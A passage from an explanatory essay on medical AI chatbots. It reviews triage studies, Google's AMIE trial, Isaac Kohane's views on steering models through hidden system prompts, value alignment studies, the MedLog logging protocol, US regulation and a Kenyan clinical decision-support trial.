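That rate is frightening, but all 64 responses concerned two illnesses. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In another 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health never recommended too little care. For minor problems, it recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses, mostly an ordinary doctor's visit. That advice would be of little use to people who can't get one.

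ChatGPT Health was also inconsistent about suicide risk. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 versions of a case in which a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but it appeared in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

The measured rate of under-triage depends on how researchers ask the question. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the model choose a letter from A to D and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each case to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the same emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original wording, 21% when the cases were rewritten in a patient's voice but still required a letter, and 50% when the rewritten cases allowed free-text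 answers. Yet every free-text answer counted as under-triage had recommended care the same day, and many free-text answers told the patient to go to an emergency department if a certain sign appeared, which a real patient could check for and report back.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, and newer models have since surpassed the ones they used. Their results don't show that the product is safe, but they do mean that 52% shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of chatbots in a calculation like the one about the rash. Neither team measured what patients would have done on their own, so neither can say whether the advice was better than none.

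*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* did compare chatbots with an alternative that British patients already have, the NHS 111 online symptom checker. ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to an emergency department. NHS 111 sent four and offered a call from a nurse for the fifth, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye. Both chatbots overstated the urgency of a kidney infection. Five emergencies is a very small sample, and the Oxford trial suggests that chatbots could lose this small advantage when ordinary people describe their own symptoms.

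### Studies in which everyone had a doctor

Google tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, on real patients in Boston, the city whose doctor shortage Kohane describes. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients of a large primary care practice chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it, but never had to. In 90% of the 98 cases they analysed, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the one doctors had settled on eight weeks later, and its first choice matched that diagnosis in 56%.

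Physicians who didn't know which plan came from whom rated AMIE's and the doctors' plans about equally safe, but thought the doctors' were more practical and better value. The doctors' diagnoses weren't quite independent of AMIE's, because the practice sent the doctors AMIE's conversation and list of possible diagnoses before they saw the patients.

Unlike Kohane's patients, these patients already belonged to the practice and had an appointment within days, and clinic staff had ruled out emergencies. The study also excluded mental health problems, the area in which uninsured Americans use chatbots more than insured ones. In October, Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* that *The Lancet* had published the study. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) noted that the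 study had no comparison group, that Google's parent company paid for it, and that the supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. A patient alone at home would have had no physician to do this. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, which Google has since replaced.

A much larger trial did have a control group. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or to go without it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it, and patients who used it found communication easier. Shorter visits could let a scarce doctor see more people. The trial supports Kohane's 2023 position that a chatbot can help before a doctor's visit, but it doesn't test his 2024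 position, because every patient went on to see a specialist.

### Can anyone test a chatbot like a drug?

Kohane doubted in 2023 that trials could settle whether a chatbot is better than no doctor. In a drug trial, researchers take patients with one condition, give some of them the drug and count a defined outcome. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this method also works for AI that reads photographs of the retina. But a conversation that begins with a cough can lead to any area of medicine, so he thought a trial of GPT-4 would have to cover all diseases and enrol thousands or even hundreds of thousands of patients. A result from Boston might not hold in China or Africa. The product would also keep changing, unlike a drug. The GPT-4 he was using in April 2023 already differed from the version he had tried the previous October.

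Kohane's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested giving GPT-4 to one population and not to another, then waiting to see which stayed healthier. Kohane replied that people in the second group would hear about GPT-4 and use it anyway, and that differences between the two healthcare systems could explain the result.

By October 2024 Kohane was writing that rigorous trials would matter. This is compatible with his earlier position if the trials address narrower questions, and in 2023 he had already accepted that a trial could work for a narrow purpose such as screening. Whether someone with a given symptom should go to hospital is a narrow question. Bean and colleagues needed less than eight weeks to put that question to about 1,300 people.

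Kohane's practical objections have held up well, however. The Oxford results came out sixteen months after the last participant finished, when the models were already old. Google's researchers switched AMIE to a faster model halfway through their study because the first was too slow. Almost a quarter of their patients had already used a chatbot for their own health, so it would now be hard to find a control group that never uses one. Weak control groups can also make chatbots look too good. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review of such trials, warns that researchers often compare an engaging chatbot with something like minimal educational material.

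None of these studies was designed to recruit people who couldn't get a doctor. A trial could recruit them from a waiting list for primary care, offer half of them a chatbot, and count missed emergencies and needless visits in both groups. If all the patients came from one health system, differences between systems could not explain the result. Many people in the control group would still use a chatbot on their own, so the trial would measure the effect of offering one. That effect is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to offer a chatbot.

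## Oversight of medical chatbots and the future of the profession

A chatbot that does well in a trial can still be altered later to serve interests other than the patient's. Kohane told the Harvard Political Review that the greatest danger in medical AI would come from "players that don't necessarily have the patient's best interests at heart". He was thinking mainly of financial motives. A company could tune a model to cut costs at the expense of one group of patients, who might never find out.

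### The growth hormone case

Kohane's usual illustration is a boy who may or may not need growth hormone. He and his colleagues published the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Yu, Healey et al., 2024). The boy is 14 and has always been shorter than about 90% of boys his age. In a test that stimulates the release of growth hormone, his level peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre. American doctors consider anything above 10 normal, while doctors in many other countries use a threshold of 7. He has no relevant mutation, and his bones look like those of a 15-year-old.

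The researchers gave these facts to GPT-4 in separate sessions. When they told it to act as a paediatric endocrinologist and ask the insurer for approval, it strongly recommended starting treatment as soon as possible. When they told it to reply as the insurer's representative, it refused to pay. In both letters it relied on the boy's bone age, presenting it as a sign that time was running out in the first and that he was growing normally in the second.

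On the 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, Kohane described the experiment as asking GPT-4 whether the boy should receive the hormone. The published prompts were more leading. GPT-4 could hardly have argued against treatment when asked for a letter requesting it, and only the insurer's prompt left the decision open. The case is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 will write a good argument for whichever side it is given than that its medical opinion changed. This is still worrying because a company can choose the side in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, which users normally can't see.

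Kohane thinks the insurer's letter was medically right. The hormone would add only a couple of inches over many years and cost tens of thousands of dollars a year. So patients can't protect themselves just by distrusting whoever stands to save money.

Hospitals have financial motives too. Peter Lee told the podcast about a visit to a dermatologist, after which a human scribe wrote that the growth on his cheek stopped him wearing a Covid mask safely. Nobody had said this during the visit, but the note secured full reimbursement. Lee suspected that an AI scribe would not have added it. Kohane agreed that this was true "today", but said most hospitals were losing money and relied on upcoding (recording care in ways that bring in higher payments). If AI interfered with this, he expected hospitals to align it towards upcoding. He had the same worry about a model that correctly told patients they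 didn't need a profitable MRI scan.

### Whose priorities the models follow

Kohane has also tested what models choose when nobody tells them whose side to take. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) imagined a primary care doctor with one free appointment the next day and two patients who want it. GPT-4o wrote 1,800 short patient descriptions. Kohane drew 200 pairs at random, decided which patient in each pair should go first, and gave the same pairs to GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times each.

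He measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Gemini scored 0.23, and GPT-4o and Claude both scored 0.17. If both answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.2 means agreement on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. On the hard pairs, no model scored above 0.11. The best score on straightforward cases was 0.34, although Harvard Magazine reported that all the models performed well on them. When Kohane showed the models 100 of his decisions on other pairs, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.26, while Gemini's fell to 0.14 and Claude's to 0.05.

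These low scores don't prove that the models had different values from Kohane's, because the models' repeated answers were barely consistent. When GPT-4o was given no examples, its repeated answers matched each other slightly less often than expected by chance. Kohane was also the only doctor involved, and a colleague might have disagreed with him just as much. He warned readers not to use the results to rank the models.

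One doctor's choices are not enough, and in *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) called for an international effort to record how both professionals and the public make such decisions. He has said he wants to test models against the choices of communities as different as those in rural India and in Chinese and American cities, and to see whether developers can adjust them to fit local values.

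A larger study, co-authored by Kohane and partly funded by OpenAI, addresses the same question. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 American doctors and 12 models 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each doctor or model gave to the patient's wishes, the patient's good, avoiding harm, and fairness. A model that kept siding with the patient's wishes, even when they conflicted with the other three, got a high weight for autonomy.

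Eight models fell within the range of the individual doctors. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. The exact weights are uncertain, because when other doctors relabelled which principles each option supported, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two models. But GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the doctors.

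Most models nearly always gave the same answer when asked ten times, but in 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. A patient who repeats a question to check a chatbot's advice will probably get the same answer and may mistake that for certainty, even though a second doctor might well have disagreed. Asking another company's chatbot is a better check, since the models' priorities varied about as much as the doctors' did. The patient still won't know whether a hidden instruction shaped either answer, but rival companies are less likely to have given their chatbots the same one.

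### Disclosure and a log of every use

Kohane told the Harvard Political Review that the public should know what data a model was trained on, and whether it serves the preferences of the patient, the healthcare system or the government. Training data can show whether a model learned from people like the patient. But it would not explain why the two growth hormone letters differed, since GPT-4 wrote both. To expose that kind of steering, a company would have to publish its system prompts or let outsiders test the finished product.

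He has also suggested giving patients an AI of their own. He said on the podcast that hospitals were adding so many separate tools to the medical record that someone had to look after the patient across all of them. He didn't know whether this should be the hospital, the company that supplies the record software or "a patient agent". At Mount Sinai he proposed personal models that would flag when a general policy didn't suit an individual. He wanted these models to also account for the needs of carers, doctors and other stakeholders, which leaves open whose needs should take priority when they conflict.

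His most developed remedy is MedLog, a standard record of each use of AI in medicine. It is modelled on syslog, the running log of events on a computer system. "What we cannot measure, we cannot regulate," he said on the podcast. Among 100,000 patients, the unnoticed 20% overdose in his earlier example would cause 4,000 extra complications. With a log, an analyst could compare complications before and after a new version of the model arrived and look up the doses it had recommended.

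Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), including Kohane as a senior author, set out the protocol's design in *A global log for medical AI*. A full record has nine fields, including the model's version, its input, its output and, where possible, the patient's outcome. The protocol had been through four pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam by June 2026, according to Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026).

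The model in the Swiss pilot had the kind of hidden error that Kohane fears. An intensive care unit in Bern used it to warn staff when a patient's circulation was about to fail. Among patients who did deteriorate within eight hours, the average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last laboratory test went out of date. The model had apparently learned that doctors who order no tests aren't worried. Staff could therefore have taken a falling score as a sign that a patient was improving when nobody had tested that patient for most of a day. Earlier testing had shown only a minor effect because it excluded periods when measurements were missing.

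None of the pilots involved a chatbot for patients, and Noori and colleagues acknowledge that MedLog would not capture consumer chatbots on personal devices. A hospital could log its own service, such as Care Connect. If a patient used a chatbot at home, the company that runs it would have to create the records, and it would seldom learn what happened to the patient afterward. A hospital that later treated the patient might never learn about the chat. To connect the chat with the outcome, someone would have to combine the company's records with the hospital's, which would create a file of people's private questions.

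### What the law covers

That file would have less legal protection than many patients expect. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on medical privacy, applies to insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors who handle data for them. It generally doesn't apply to a technology company that offers a chatbot directly to the public, so when a patient uploads a hospital record to such a chatbot, HIPAA doesn't protect that copy. The patient then depends mostly on the company's privacy policy, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce, and on the laws of some states. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026), law professor Glenn Cohen warns that sharing medical records with AI can expose people to new risks.

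Federal control over the advice itself is also limited, though Carey Goldberg went too far when she said on the podcast that the United States had no standing regulation of AI in medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had by then cleared more than 1,000 AI applications for clinical use. But the FDA's authority depends largely on what a maker intends its product to do. Software sold to find tumours on scans needs clearance, whereas a general chatbot whose maker says it isn't for diagnosis can usually avoid it.

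### Who should write the rules

Kohane told the Harvard Political Review that it was premature to regulate how people use medical AI when nobody knew how they would use it. On the 2025 podcast, Goldberg argued that growth needs rules, saying that biotechnology had flourished in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because the city had set rules on matters such as laboratory waste.

Kohane answered that some regulation "just locks down the present", and he repeated a warning from their book that premature regulation might focus on the wrong thing. His own change of emphasis illustrates this risk. In 2023 a regulator would probably have concentrated on models making things up. Two years later Kohane thought this was becoming less of a problem for doctors, and he was more worried about the values built into the models.

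Kohane accepted that regulation could help by settling who is liable when something goes wrong. He saw the lack of federal rules as a chance for health leaders to say, "this is the regulation we need", but he had seen no evidence that they were doing so. Goldberg agreed that the chance existed, and added that a rule that made sense at the time might not six months later.

Kohane's plan would give oversight to health leaders, who have a conflict of interest because they run the hospitals that he expects to align AI towards upcoding. They also have no authority over a chatbot on a patient's phone. Kohane had earlier told the Harvard Political Review that the values and goals of medical AI, and who pays for it, "will require regulation". For consumer chatbots, regulation is more realistic than waiting for the profession to lead.

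### Autonomy earned case by case

On the podcast, Lee and Kohane also discussed a proposal to license medical AI much as states license doctors. Lee was sceptical, because a medical licence assumes that the applicant already has common sense and cares about human life, and no exam tests for either. Kohane pointed out that people learn on the job, and that doctors who often perform a procedure get better results. He suggested supervising AI at first and letting it work alone once "it's done a thousand of them", but added that medicine had no practical setting for testing it this way.

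It would be easiest to start with a very narrow task. Suppose an AI could prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. This schedule would follow Kohane's principle, though he did not give one himself.

A record of cases can reveal common harms but may miss rare ones. If complications rose from 1% to 5%, as in Kohane's overdose example, 100 patients would have about five complications instead of one, which a reviewer might put down to bad luck. In 500 patients it would be 25 instead of five, which is hard to miss if someone follows the patients up. But a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among the first 500. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but much less so for chest pain. A safe record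 with one version of a model is also weak evidence that the next version is safe.

General-purpose chatbots never went through the supervised stage. Millions of people were asking them for medical advice before any doctor had checked the first hundred answers.

### Running out of doctors

Kohane doesn't expect AI to put most doctors out of work. "I just think we're running out of doctors," he said in 2025, although he thought AI could automate some robotic surgery. Shaywitz reports that a year earlier Kohane told Peter Attia that nurse practitioners and physician assistants with AI could fill in for absent primary care doctors, "because there's literally no doctor to replace". Kohane had gone further in March 2023, suggesting that a nurse practitioner or physician assistant with AI could generally provide better care than a typical primary care doctor without it, according to *Welcome to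 the AI Irruption* (Shaywitz, 2023).

The best evidence on AI for non-physician clinicians comes from Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. In a trial published in 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an LLM built into the medical record. The model reviewed each officer's entries and raised a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days.

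Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no significant difference, though a modest benefit remains possible. Experts judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group. The model cost about four cents per patient, and the researchers found no sign that it caused harm.

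Some of the possible benefit may have been lost because officers didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice only 19.5% of the time, and the experts thought 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

The trial doesn't test Kohane's 2023 claim directly, because no patients saw a doctor for comparison, but it counts against the idea that adding AI is enough to transform the results of a clinician with less training. The low failure rate in both groups suggests that clinical officers can handle much everyday illness without AI, at least over two weeks. Most of the patients had fevers or infections, and only 1.5% were over 55. In the United States, much of the growing need for care comes from older people with several chronic illnesses, and problems with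 their care could develop over years.

### The expert paradox

Primary care may also be the field where AI has the most trouble helping. Kohane's "expert paradox" is that the narrower a medical specialty is, the easier it is to build AI for it. AI can read an ultrasound of the heart very well, he said on the podcast, but "understanding the fullness of the human condition" is hard, and that is what primary care doctors do best. So some of the best-paid work in medicine is easier for AI than some of the worst-paid. Harvard Magazine reports that nearly three quarters of the AI applications the FDA has cleared are in radiology, and that Kohane thinks the paradox could eventually raise the value of primary care.

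The FDA figure fits the paradox but doesn't prove it. Radiology produces digital images in standard formats and makes a lot of money, so companies would favour it even if primary care were equally easy. Goldberg objected that general-purpose models are broad and should therefore suit broad problems. Kohane replied by discussing cancer and surgery, which didn't quite answer her objection.

The paradox also weakens his case for chatbots. If primary care is the hardest part of medicine for AI, patients without a primary care doctor are relying on AI where it is least able to replace a doctor. Chatbots can still help with narrower primary care questions, such as whether a rash needs attention this week, but they are less likely to replace a doctor who has known the patient for ten years and notices when something has changed.

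### AI without a clinician

Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in OpenAI, go much further than Kohane. In a 2026 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, they argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at several core tasks. They predict that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not those physicians use AI. If they are right, Kohane's pairing of a nurse practitioner with a chatbot would be temporary.

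Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that doing better on measurable tasks doesn't always mean better care. He says in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that medicine learned this over decades of quality improvement, when some of the measures hospitals adopted had little effect on patients' health. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the paperwork improved but treatment failures did not fall significantly. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now.

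Emanuel and Khosla could draw the opposite lesson from the Kenyan trial. The officers often ignored good advice, so their involvement may have made the results worse. But the experts also rated 42 of the 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and if AI had worked alone, nobody could have overruled them. The trial can't settle the dispute because AI treated no patients alone. A better test of Emanuel and Khosla's prediction would let AI treat some patients alone for a narrow complaint such as acne, and would record how the patients fared as well as whether a physician agreed with the prescription.
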